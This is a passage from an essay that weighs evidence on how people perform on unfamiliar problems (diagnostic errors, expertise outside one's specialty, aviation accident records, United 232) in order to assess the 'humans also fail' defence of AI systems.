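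*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022) estimates an overall diagnostic error rate of 5.7% of emergency department visits. This estimate comes from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland, with a total of 1,758 patients. Ten professional organisations in emergency medicine objected to the report's accuracy and its use of evidence, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*.

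### Common diseases

None of these totals separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, and the outpatient figure deliberately excludes many of the unfamiliar ones. Singh and colleagues left out atypical presentations, in which a disease appears in an unusual way. They counted an error only if the evidence available at the time should have led the doctor towards the right diagnosis. They also acknowledge that their computer search did not adequately capture errors involving uncommon diseases. So most of the 12 million are people whose doctors missed a recognisable condition.

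Singh, Giardina and colleagues examined 190 confirmed diagnostic errors and found 68 different missed diseases (*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, 2013). Most of the diseases were common in primary care, and pneumonia was the most frequent, at 6.7% of the errors.

Common diseases also account for much of the serious harm. The 15 diseases that Newman-Toker's team studied individually cause 50.7% of it, and just five of them (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer) cause 38.7%. A selection from their estimates shows how differently the miss rate and the total harm behave:

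| Disease | US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% | 21,000 |
| Meningitis and encephalitis | 47,000 | 25.6% | 7,000 |
| Endocarditis (infection of the heart's lining) | 34,000 | 25.5% | 5,000 |
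| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

Doctors miss most spinal abscesses, but the condition is so rare that the total harm is small. The three least common diseases in the table together cause about 17,000 serious harms a year, or 2% of the national estimate. Rarity cannot fully explain the miss rates, however, because doctors miss strokes more than ten times as often as heart attacks, even though the two are about equally common.

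### Common diseases with unusual symptoms

Stroke is a good test of how unusual symptoms affect diagnosis, because the same disease can cause different symptoms. In the emergency department review, doctors initially missed about 4% of strokes that caused weakness, a classic sign, but 40% of those that caused dizziness or vertigo. Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, so doctors have little reason to suspect a stroke. Similarly, doctors are several times more likely to miss a stroke in younger patients.

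These figures give a rough estimate of how many missed strokes look unusual. If doctors miss 17% of all strokes but only 4% of those with weakness, then at most 4/17 of missed strokes (about 24%) would involve weakness, and at least three-quarters would lack this classic symptom. The estimate is crude because the percentages come from different studies, and some patients without weakness will have had other well-known signs, such as slurred speech. Still, it suggests that unusual symptoms play a large part in missed strokes, which are the most harmful diagnostic errors, even though stroke is a common disease.

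Other diseases show the same pattern. Harada and colleagues collected 56 papers on atypical presentations and diagnostic error in internal medicine, and nearly all reported some link between the two. In one study of 434,877 people with heart attacks, those without chest pain were less likely to be admitted with that as their initial diagnosis. The emergency department review likewise found that mild, passing, nonspecific or atypical symptoms were the most consistent predictors of error.

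Part of the link could be circular, because a reviewer who knows that a doctor missed the disease may be readier to call its symptoms atypical, and only 30 of the 56 papers defined an atypical presentation. The link also depends on how atypical a case must be to count. When Harada's group reviewed 930 outpatients at a Japanese university hospital, 21.7% counted as atypical by a loose criterion and 6.7% by a strict one. The link with error appeared under the loose criterion and weakened under the strict one, with most errors among the slightly to moderately atypical cases. One possible reason is that doctors are more careful with very strange cases than with slightly strange ones, which they can mistake for something ordinary.

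### Rare diseases

Published case reports give a very different impression of what doctors get wrong. Among 560 reports of diagnostic errors, 83% concerned uncommon diseases, and only 11% concerned a common disease with typical symptoms. The 83% mostly reflects what gets published, because doctors write case reports about patients they find instructive, and few journals would publish a report of a missed pneumonia.

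The share of serious harm due to rare diseases is unknown. About half of the 795,000 harms come from diseases other than the 15 named ones, a group that would include most rare diseases. Newman-Toker and colleagues had no separate error rates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, so they applied the average rate of the named ones. For all other diseases, they extrapolated from these three groups. Rare diseases could therefore account for a large part of the national total.

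In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays of people living with a rare disease*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 people with rare diseases in 41 European countries. On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis, and 56% of patients waited over six months after first seeing a health professional. These delays include waits for appointments and tests as well as mistakes in reasoning, and the average excludes people who are still undiagnosed.

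Even so, a delay of years differs from the pilots' failures. A doctor who has never seen a disease may reasonably begin by testing for more likely ones. If the patient's condition worsens slowly, a sensible search can take so long that the diagnosis counts as late. The same search may take too long for a spinal abscess, which can paralyse a patient within days.

### Confidence on hard cases

A doctor who knows that a case is beyond them can ask for help, so it matters whether confidence falls when accuracy does. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013) tested it with 118 US physicians and four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only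 from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

Accuracy thus fell by about nine-tenths and confidence by about one-ninth. More confident physicians also asked for fewer further tests, which matters because a test can correct a mistaken belief. The 5.8% accuracy rate deserves less weight because it comes from two cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and harder or easier cases could have produced almost any figure. The small drop in confidence is more informative because the choice of cases does not explain it.

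A similar gap appears in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, where 127 physiotherapists diagnosed three virtual patients with back pain. On the easy case, 94.5% chose the same diagnosis. Only 44.1% chose the most common diagnosis on the medium case, and 41.7% on the difficult one, so whichever diagnosis was right, more than half of the participants were wrong on each. Average confidence fell from 75.7 out of 100 on the easy case to about 62 on the other two.

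Doctors can partly tell when a case is difficult. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee doctors in internal medicine rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than those they got right, and put more effort into them. But the more accurate trainees were hardly more confident than the others (R² = 0.03). Trainees wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a European study of facial skin lesions, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, accuracy also seemed to be related to how difficult doctors found a lesion rather than how confident they felt. To get doctors to seek help at the right moments, hospitals might do better to ask them how hard a case seems than how sure they are.

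These doctors noticed some of the difficulty but adjusted their confidence far too little, which weakens Gorman's argument for having people catch what automated checks miss. This doesn't show whether AI systems are any better calibrated.

### The gorilla in the scan

Radiologists can also fail to notice that a scan contains anything unusual. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The radiologists scrolled through 100 to 500 images per scan. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images.

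In one study, 20 of 24 radiologists did not report seeing a gorilla that had been inserted into the scans they were examining. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else.

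The experiment shows that expertise does not guarantee that a person will notice something unexpected, even when looking straight at it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the untrained people who did the same task saw the gorilla either, so the experiment doesn't show that expertise made the radiologists worse. In a better-known version, which used a video of people passing a basketball, skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

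The result's implications for patients are also unclear, because a radiologist who overlooks a gorilla has not missed a disease. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists learn to detect incidental findings, meaning those outside their main task, and may have specific search strategies for them. These strategies cover known problems, and a gorilla is not one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments that used medically relevant surprises, such as a large breast mass in a scan that radiologists were checking for something else. Those experiments are better models of clinical work, though a breast mass is much less novel to a radiologist than a gorilla.

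### The protections around a doctor

A diagnosis is seldom a single decision, and the healthcare system gives doctors several chances to correct it. The simplest is follow-up. A doctor may send a patient home with instructions to come back if the fever lasts, and by then the disease is often easier to recognise. Singh's team therefore did not count appropriate decisions to watch and wait as errors. The quick return visits that their computer searched for also gave the same clinician or another one a chance to correct the mistake.

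Tests provide another check and probably help explain the low miss rate for heart attacks. Emergency departments routinely give patients with chest pain an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. No equally simple test rules out a stroke in a dizzy patient. The hospital matters too. In one study of emergency departments, individual hospitals missed between 0% and 29% of heart attacks.

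Gorman's formula for automated jobs also applies to these protections. If a doctor gets 89% of dangerous cases right and a later check catches half of the errors, the final accuracy is 1 − (0.11 × 0.5), or 94.5%. The benefit is smaller if the check tends to fail on the same cases as the doctor. For example, a colleague who reads the first doctor's notes about an "ear problem" may look for an ear problem too.

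*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after a referral to the Mayo Clinic. The clinic confirmed the original diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and replaced it with a distinctly different one in 21%. Primary care clinicians had chosen to refer these patients, many presumably because the cases were puzzling, so the 21% is not an error rate for primary care. It also includes cases in which the first clinician recognised the limits of their knowledge and sought help.

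The diagnosis changes less often when patients themselves ask for the second opinion. In a US programme that Meyer, Singh and Graber described in 2015, it changed for 14.8% of nearly 7,000 patients. In both studies, some changes may not have been improvements, since the second doctor can also be wrong.

An AI system that diagnoses from a written summary, with no follow-up, should be compared with doctors working under the same conditions, like the physicians given the four written cases. Doctors in hospitals also have colleagues, laboratory tests and a second look at the patient. The national estimates cover the harm that occurs despite these safeguards.

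### Support for the premise that people fail under novelty

Diagnostic error supports the premise. Doctors miss strokes ten times as often when the symptom is dizziness instead of weakness, and they also miss a high proportion of spinal abscesses. Even so, they recognise 60% of strokes that cause dizziness at the first attempt. The more famous figures, 12 million errors and 795,000 serious harms, are weaker evidence because they come largely from common diseases, and the first leaves out atypical presentations altogether. Citing them to excuse an AI system's failure on a strange case compares that failure with doctors' failures on many ordinary ones.

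All these rates also count only missed diseases. A doctor or an AI system could miss no strokes by sending every dizzy patient for a scan, at great cost and with some harm to healthy people. To compare doctors and AI systems fairly, researchers would need to count false alarms as well.

The error studies provide no misdiagnosis rate for unprecedented diseases, because a reviewer cannot fault a doctor for missing a diagnosis that does not yet exist. A chart review also would not record a doctor's success in recognizing that a case is new. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles treated five previously healthy young men for a type of pneumonia that normally affects only people with badly weakened immune systems. The doctors could not have diagnosed AIDS, which had no name yet, but they saw that the cases did not fit anything they knew and published a report.

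## How much skill do experts keep outside their specialty?

A stroke patient who feels dizzy usually sees an emergency physician or a family doctor before a neurologist, so some of the missed strokes probably involved capable doctors working outside their specialty. Similarly, an on-call engineer who knows databases may have to repair a network. How much skill experts keep in such situations matters for the "humans also fail" reply, because an AI system can beat an expert much more easily outside the expert's specialty than within it.

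### Why expertise is narrow

Much of the research on this question uses chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. In a standard experiment, players look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it from memory. Strong players do far better than weak ones when the position comes from a real game. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that strong players remember small groups of pieces, called chunks, as single items. A castled king with its rook and three pawns is one item to a master and five to a beginner. Players also associate chunks with moves that tend to work, so a good move often occurs to them as soon as they recognise the position.

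Gobet and Simon compared a computer simulation with a human experiment and estimated that a chess master stores some 50,000 chunks. They also found that players remembered positions less well when the positions were mirrored, which preserves most of the relationships between the pieces but puts them on different squares. They concluded that each chunk is a pattern in a particular place on the board.

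When researchers scatter the chess pieces at random, players have little left to recognise. Strong players still generally keep a small lead, according to a review whose abstract appears in Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007), so the common claim that masters lose their advantage is slightly too strong.

The philosopher Daniel Kilov collects similar results for other skills in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2020). In one experiment, skilled Tetris players were better than less skilled players at mentally rotating Tetris shapes, but no better at rotating other shapes. In another, air-traffic controllers, who keep track of many aircraft at once, were no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colours.

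### Chess players outside their own openings

A random board is a harsh test, because no chess player has to play from one. A more realistic test is an opening that the player does not normally use. Serious players specialise in a few openings (standard sequences of first moves) and learn the positions that arise from them. When White starts by advancing the king's pawn, one player may reply with the French Defence and an equally strong player with the Sicilian.

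Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, asked expert chess players to remember positions and solve problems, some from their own openings and some from others. The players specialized in different openings but had similar general skill. In their own openings, the players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger.

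Chess psychologists usually take a standard deviation to be 200 points on the Elo rating scale. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 200 points, E is about 0.76. If two equally rated players could play a match in which only one of them knew the positions, the specialist might therefore take about three-quarters of the points. This is only a rough translation, since the experiment measured memory and problem solving rather than results in games.

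Losing 200 rating points is a large handicap against an equally rated opponent, but it leaves most of an expert's skill intact. A grandmaster rated 2600 who played like a 2400 would still expect to score about 97% against a good club player rated 1800.

In unfamiliar positions, the players also considered more moves and looked less far ahead than they did in familiar ones. This is a reasonable general strategy when a player does not know which moves are promising, but it did not make up for the missing knowledge.

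### Old patterns and new rules

Stored patterns can also hurt performance when they almost fit. A player may see a familiar way to win, stop looking, and miss a shorter one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured how much a familiar solution hurts experts' performance by giving chess players problems that also had a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations, or some 600 rating points, weaker. In an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, only 11% of players' solutions were the best one when a familiar alternative was available. When a matched group saw the same problems with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, 69% found the best solution, so most players were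 evidently capable of finding it.

Surprised pilots have similar trouble replacing a frame that no longer fits. But the effect was weaker in better players, so more expertise gave some protection.

Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch altered the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the modified game against a computer. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, and others were structural, such as changing who leads the next round of play. Kilov writes that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change. Bilalić and colleagues report more specifically that experts had more trouble adapting to the structural changes, while superficial changes disrupted novices more.

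The experts still played modified bridge better than the novices, although their performance fell further because they had more skill to lose. Anyone who needed a partner for the modified game should still have picked an expert. The size of a drop in performance shows how much someone depended on the old conditions, but the choice between two candidates depends on how well each performs after the drop.

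Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. This is a fair point about the psychology of expertise, but it is less helpful to an employer, because the rules of real jobs change. Kilov cites a study of tax accountants in which experts were worse than novices at using a new law that had made an old rule about deductions obsolete. This was presumably because the experts still thought of the old rule, which gave a definite but wrong answer.

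### Psychologists in another subfield

Scientists spend much of their time on problems that nobody has solved, so they may rely less than chess players on recognising patterns. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tested this with a problem about memory. People remember material better if they spread out their study sessions, and at the time even memory researchers did not know why. Participants had up to 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer and decide between two proposed explanations. The computer generated results from a mathematical model of memory.

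Four participants were psychologists who specialised in memory. Six were social and developmental psychologists with equally strong publication records, but they averaged 1.5 papers on memory, compared with the specialists' 20. The other 30 were undergraduates, whom the researchers divided by their scores on a mathematics test.

| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Stronger students | Weaker students |
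|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories when designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Correct conclusions about the effects of single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment in which all scores were extremely high or low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

The psychologists from other subfields kept their general skills. Like the specialists, they designed experiments to test the theories, chose sensible comparisons and supported their conclusions with evidence, while over a third of the students justified at least one conclusion purely by opinion. But the non-specialist psychologists lacked the specialists' knowledge of memory experiments. For example, they often failed to match the gaps between study sessions to the delay before the test, even though this match was important under one of the theories. All four specialists discovered that the other theory was wrong,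 but far fewer of the remaining participants did.

The groups were very small, and the 17% in the table is one psychologist out of six. Schunn and Anderson also used a loose statistical threshold (p < 0.2) for some comparisons because they had so few experts. The broad difference between general and specialised skills is more reliable than any single row in the table.

They also describe an experiment by Jan Maarten Schraagen, who asked people to design a taste test for Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in sensory psychology. But specialists rated the other psychologists' designs much worse, because designs that were logical were unlikely to work in practice. A manager without the relevant knowledge might miss such a flaw, since the reasoning looks sound.

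General skills may not transfer to fields far from an expert's own. James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would increase crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who specialised in other regions, like those who specialised in the Soviet Union, spent a long time analysing the problem and proposed a few broad solutions, but only the Soviet Union specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. Chemists, though experienced scientists, approached the problem much as undergraduates did. They may have had the necessary skills but known too little about politics to apply them.

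### Surgeons who seldom perform an operation

Experiments show what experts can do on a chosen task, while hospital records show what happens to patients. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, examined eight types of major operation on 695,987 older Americans by 25,152 surgeons. They defined a surgeon's specialisation in an operation as

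s = vⱼ / v

where vⱼ is the number of times the surgeon performed that operation and v is the total number of operations of all kinds. A surgeon who does 20 operations, all of them heart valve replacements, is therefore more specialised than one who does 100 operations including 40 valve replacements, although the second surgeon has replaced twice as many valves.

The researchers compared deaths within 30 days between the least and the most specialised quarter of surgeons, after adjusting for how often the surgeons performed the operation. They also made the reverse comparison, between surgeons who performed it least and most often, after adjusting for specialisation. These are the six operations for which specialisation made a clear difference:

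| Operation | Reduction in deaths with most specialised surgeons | Reduction in deaths with highest-volume surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Heart valve replacement | 46% | 22% |
| Repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm | 42% | 74% |
| Removal of the bladder | 41% | no clear difference |
| Clearing of a neck artery | 28% | no clear difference |
| Removal of lung tissue | 28% | no clear difference |
| Coronary artery bypass | 15% | 35% |

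The largest absolute difference was for aneurysm repair, at 2.8 percentage points, or one death for every 36 patients. The smallest was for clearing a neck artery, at 0.3 points, or one death for every 334. The results for the other two operations, on the pancreas and the oesophagus, were too uncertain to show a difference.

Even the least specialised surgeons belonged to an appropriate surgical specialty, so they were familiar with the field. Surgeons in the least specialised quarter for aneurysm repair performed about one such operation a year on Medicare patients, out of nearly 100 operations in total. Those in the most specialised quarter performed about 15, out of a similar total.

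The weakness of such records is that patients are not assigned to surgeons by lottery.

Specialists may attract healthier patients, or hospitals may send them the most difficult ones. Sahni and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and differences between hospitals, and found that the patients of more and less specialised surgeons had broadly similar records. They could not adjust for anything missing from the insurance records. Surgeons may also specialise in an operation because they are good at it. The researchers therefore do not claim that specialising would itself save lives.

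### The same case for different doctors

A study can rule out differences between cases by giving specialists and non-specialists the same one. The chess experiment on openings did this with positions that were within one player's specialty but outside another's. Similarly, a specialist and a non-specialist radiologist can read the same scan. Two surgeons cannot independently perform the same operation on one patient, so a surgical study would have to assign patients at random.

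At Johns Hopkins Hospital, specialists in brain and spine imaging routinely give second opinions on scans that radiologists elsewhere have already read. In *Second-Opinion Consultations in Neuroradiology* (2010), Zan, Yousem and colleagues compared the two readings of 4,534 scans and found a clinically important difference in 7.7% of cases. Where later evidence settled the diagnosis, the second reading was right 84% of the time.

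Differences between patients cannot explain this result, because both readers examined the same scan. But the second reader may have known more about the patient by then, and some of the first readers may have been specialists too. Patients at Johns Hopkins also tend to have unusual or serious conditions, yet the two readings had no important disagreement in more than nine out of ten cases.

Written cases also let researchers control which patients doctors assess. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, Hashem and colleagues (2003) gave four cases each to 32 doctors from four branches of internal medicine. The doctors tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty. They thought of more diagnoses within it than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable.

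This habit could be sensible in a specialist's own clinic. Suppose half of the chest pain patients who see a cardiologist have heart disease, compared with one in ten of those who see a family doctor. A symptom that is three times as common in patients with heart disease as in those without it would then raise the probability of heart disease to 75% in the cardiologist's clinic, but only 25% in the family doctor's. A cardiologist who covers for a family doctor and keeps the old assumptions will overdiagnose heart disease, despite interpreting the symptom correctly. The experiment demonstrates this tendency, but it doesn't show how often doctors outside their specialty reach the wrong diagnosis.

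### Forecasters

Experts can lose outside their specialty only the advantage they have within it. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. They gave probabilities for outcomes both inside and outside their specialties, such as whether a government would keep power or a country's economy would grow faster.

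The specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who answered the same questions. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Moderate knowledge seems to have helped, but years of further specialisation added almost nothing.

Political forecasting differs from chess, probably because forecasters get little useful practice. A chess player learns within an hour whether a plan worked and can try it again, while a forecaster may wait five years, by which time the situation that prompted the forecast no longer exists. Without regular patterns and prompt feedback, an expert has little to store in memory.

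Tetlock's result gives defenders of AI a better argument than most examples of human failure do. If specialist forecasters are no better than well-informed outsiders, organisations gain little by sending a question to the right specialist. This argument applies to long-range political forecasts but not to surgery, where specialisation is associated with large differences in mortality.

### Questions from someone else's PhD

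*GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that allows a more direct comparison with AI. People who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field then answered them, as did experts from different fields, so a physicist might face a question about organic chemistry.

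Experts in the right field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Experts from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on the average question and could search the web, but not use AI assistants. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%. If chance counts as zero skill, the experts from other fields had (34 − 25) / (65 − 25), or a little under a quarter, of the specialists' advantage over guessing.

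This loss is much larger than the chess players', but the question writers received bonuses for making the questions hard for outsiders even with a search engine. An ordinary question from another field would be easier to look up, so the 34% would be a poor estimate of how a physicist does on chemistry in general.

AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. It contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly, or nearly so, and most outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way pushed the outsiders' score on the subset below chance, to about 22%, and inflated the original experts' score to about 81%. When OpenAI later recruited a new group of PhD-level experts, they scored about 70%.

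GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached about 78% on the Diamond subset in 2024, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The leading models now score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between them. They outscore experts answering questions in their own field as well as experts from other fields. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data since 2023, but a steady rise across models from several companies is hard to attribute to leakage alone.

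### Breadth and the right specialist

People have limited time to learn, so they gain depth partly by giving up breadth. Developers train language models on text from almost every field, so a model can learn chemistry without giving up physics. A model may therefore have a large advantage over a specialist on questions that span two fields, even if it is no better than a specialist within either one. That advantage would not mean the model handles novelty better, because a chemistry question that is new to a physicist may closely resemble thousands of pages in the model's training data.

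Organisations normally send a chemistry question to a chemist, not a physicist, and a hospital sends a puzzling brain scan to someone who reads brain scans all day. Referral is part of the human standard, so a system that beats an expert working outside their specialty has not yet beaten the specialist who would normally be asked. GPQA results suggest that models can now beat the right specialist on exam questions. They don't show whether models have the practical knowledge that Schraagen's psychologists lacked, such as which taste tests would fail when real people drank the cola.

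Sometimes, though, the right specialist is not available. An engineer may be alone on the night shift, or a ship's doctor may be several days from port. A small rural hospital may have no surgeon who performs a particular operation often, and a patient with a ruptured artery may die during the transfer to a larger hospital. Sahni and colleagues suggest that such hospitals could at least use specialisation to decide which of their surgeons should operate. In all these cases, the realistic alternative to an AI system is the non-specialist who is there, so a system that outperforms that person would be an improvement.

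A specialist can also be hard to find because nobody knows which kind is needed. A patient with joint pain, a rash and failing kidneys may see three specialists, each inclined to diagnose a disease from their own field. An AI system with broad knowledge could help by suggesting where to send the patient, even if a human specialist then makes the diagnosis. The system would need to avoid a similar bias towards the diseases that appear most often in its training data.

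No one specialises in an unprecedented event. The most useful person may be an expert in a neighbouring field who knows enough to notice what doesn't fit, as the immunologist Michael Gottlieb did with five pneumonia patients in Los Angeles in 1981.

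## Do records of human failure measure how well people handle novelty?

Michael Gottlieb's five patients are on record because he published a report about them. People who cope with something unfamiliar usually carry on with their work without recording it. When someone fails, an accident investigator, insurer or lawyer may write it down. Anyone who judges human performance from these records will therefore find many failures and few successes.

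The missing successes matter because a failure rate is a fraction:

failure rate = failures / (failures + successes)

Thirty reports of people mishandling a fault mean a failure rate of 75% if the fault occurred 40 times, but less than 1% if it occurred 4,000 times. The count of occurrences can also be incomplete, as when Air France's pilots did not report some losses of airspeed readings.

### What accident records leave out

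Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and some companies have concluded that flying would be safer without pilots. In 2016, Uber argued that because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, operators of its planned air taxis should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. In a 2019 report for NASA, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues object that such conclusions rely on a small and unrepresentative sample. The industry collects a lot of data on errors and very little on what pilots do when flights go well.

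The 80% figure would not support Uber's conclusion even if every accident report were perfect. Suppose 80 of 100 accidents involve human error and the other 20 are purely mechanical. If engineers eliminated the mechanical accidents, human error would account for 100% of the rest, even though pilots would be making no more mistakes than before.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Military planners had mapped the bullet holes on returning bombers and wanted to add armour where the holes were densest. Wald advised them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident files are also selected by outcome, but they contain only the flights that went wrong, while Wald's sample contained only survivors.

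The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the traditional approach to safety Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, and it treats people mainly as a source of error. In his Safety-II, safety means having as many things as possible go right, which he credits to people constantly adjusting their work. The approaches are compatible. After an accident, a Safety-I investigator asks why the crew mishandled a fault, and a Safety-II investigator also asks how other crews managed the same fault.

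Successes are hard to collect because people rarely report them. Pilots and air traffic controllers told the NASA team that their colleagues regarded adapting to disturbances as part of the job. The team therefore looked for successes in flight recordings. They took 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach and 500 that had not. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate, moment by moment, how likely a flight was to end up too fast. On some of the normal flights, the estimated risk rose and then fell again. In one case it dropped sharply when the selected speed was reset from an unusually high value to a lower one.

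Nobody would file an incident report about such a correction, so the method finds some of the missing successes. But excessive speed on an approach is one of the most familiar problems in flying. These recordings can improve estimates of how well pilots handle routine disturbances, but they give little idea of how they handle novel ones.

### The ratio of 157,000 to one

NASA researchers have also tried to estimate how far human successes outnumber human failures. They calculated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident that human error contributes to, and published the result in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, a North American pilots' union.

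The calculation needs three figures. Airlines worldwide made 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents, or one accident for every 629,000 flights. Human error plays a part in about 80% of accidents. The third figure comes from PARC/CAST, a working group of US regulators and the aviation industry that reported in 2013. It used data from trained observers who had sat in on 9,155 ordinary airline flights, and who noted a malfunction that the crew had to manage on 20% of them. The ratio is therefore

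629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, present the same figures as a table of outcomes. Barshi (2023), in *People are the weak link in the system*, a NASA presentation, fills in the numbers:

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention or error identified | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| None identified | 195,199,690 | 78 |

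In the top row, the left column counts flights on which pilots dealt with a malfunction, but the right column counts accidents involving any human error, whether or not anything on the aircraft had malfunctioned. Dividing one by the other does not give a success rate, because the 310 accidents are not the failures among the roughly 48.8 million attempts to handle a malfunction.

Barshi calls the calculation a thought experiment and rejects both of its percentages. He argues that human limitations contribute to every accident, since people also design and maintain the aircraft, and that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. But if both percentages are 100%, the ratio becomes 629,000, which is just the number of flights per accident. That number could be high because the pilots are excellent or because the aircraft hardly need them.

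The ratio also doesn't show how many accidents pilots prevent, because most malfunctions might have been harmless anyway. If one in 10,000 would have caused an accident without the crew's help, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, far more than the 310 to which human error contributed. If only one in a million would have done so, they prevented about 49. The break-even point is one in 157,000. (Pilots also prevent accidents that have nothing to do with malfunctions, for example by avoiding storms, and the calculation leaves these out.)

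There is some evidence that the typical malfunction is minor. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents PARC/CAST reviewed, while observers noted one on 20% of ordinary flights. The comparison is rough, because observers and accident investigators apply different standards, and PARC/CAST chose accidents relevant to automated flight systems. Still, if most malfunctions were dangerous, they should be much more common in accidents than on ordinary flights.

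The more serious problem for the "humans also fail" reply is that most malfunctions are familiar. According to PARC/CAST, pilots regularly manage them with procedures and checklists written for them. In rare cases, no checklist applies and the crew has to rely on general knowledge and skill. If one malfunction in a million were unprecedented in this sense, there would have been about 49 of them in the decade. Crews could have crashed every time without changing the ratio, since the 388 accidents would already include those crashes.

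The NASA researchers have a good argument against inferring from accident files that pilots are a liability. But neither their ratio nor the 80% figure can show how well people handle novelty.

### United Airlines 232

One of the best-documented unprecedented failures happened on United Airlines flight 232 on 19 July 1989. The three-engined DC-10, with 296 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet when a fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. The damage drained all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered losing all three so unlikely that they had not written a procedure for it. In the closest simulator exercise that crews had to pass, only two of the systems failed.

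The aircraft entered a descending turn to the right, and the first officer found that he could not control it. The captain reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew steered with the two remaining engines, using more thrust on one side to turn and changing the total thrust to climb or descend. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help. He worked the two throttles, one in each hand, while the captain and first officer tried the flight controls. The crew radioed United's maintenance specialists, who had no useful advice.

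An aircraft with its controls stuck tends to return to one particular airspeed. If it slows, it loses lift and descends, which makes it speed up. The extra speed produces more lift, so the aircraft climbs and slows again. These cycles, called phugoids, each lasted about a minute on flight 232. The pilots could reduce the swings with small, well-timed changes of thrust, but a manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so in the last half-minute before landing they could not undo much of what they had already done.

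They reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure. The aircraft came in at about 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute and lined up with a closed runway. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. The wingtip hit first, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of his injuries a month later. The other 184 survived.

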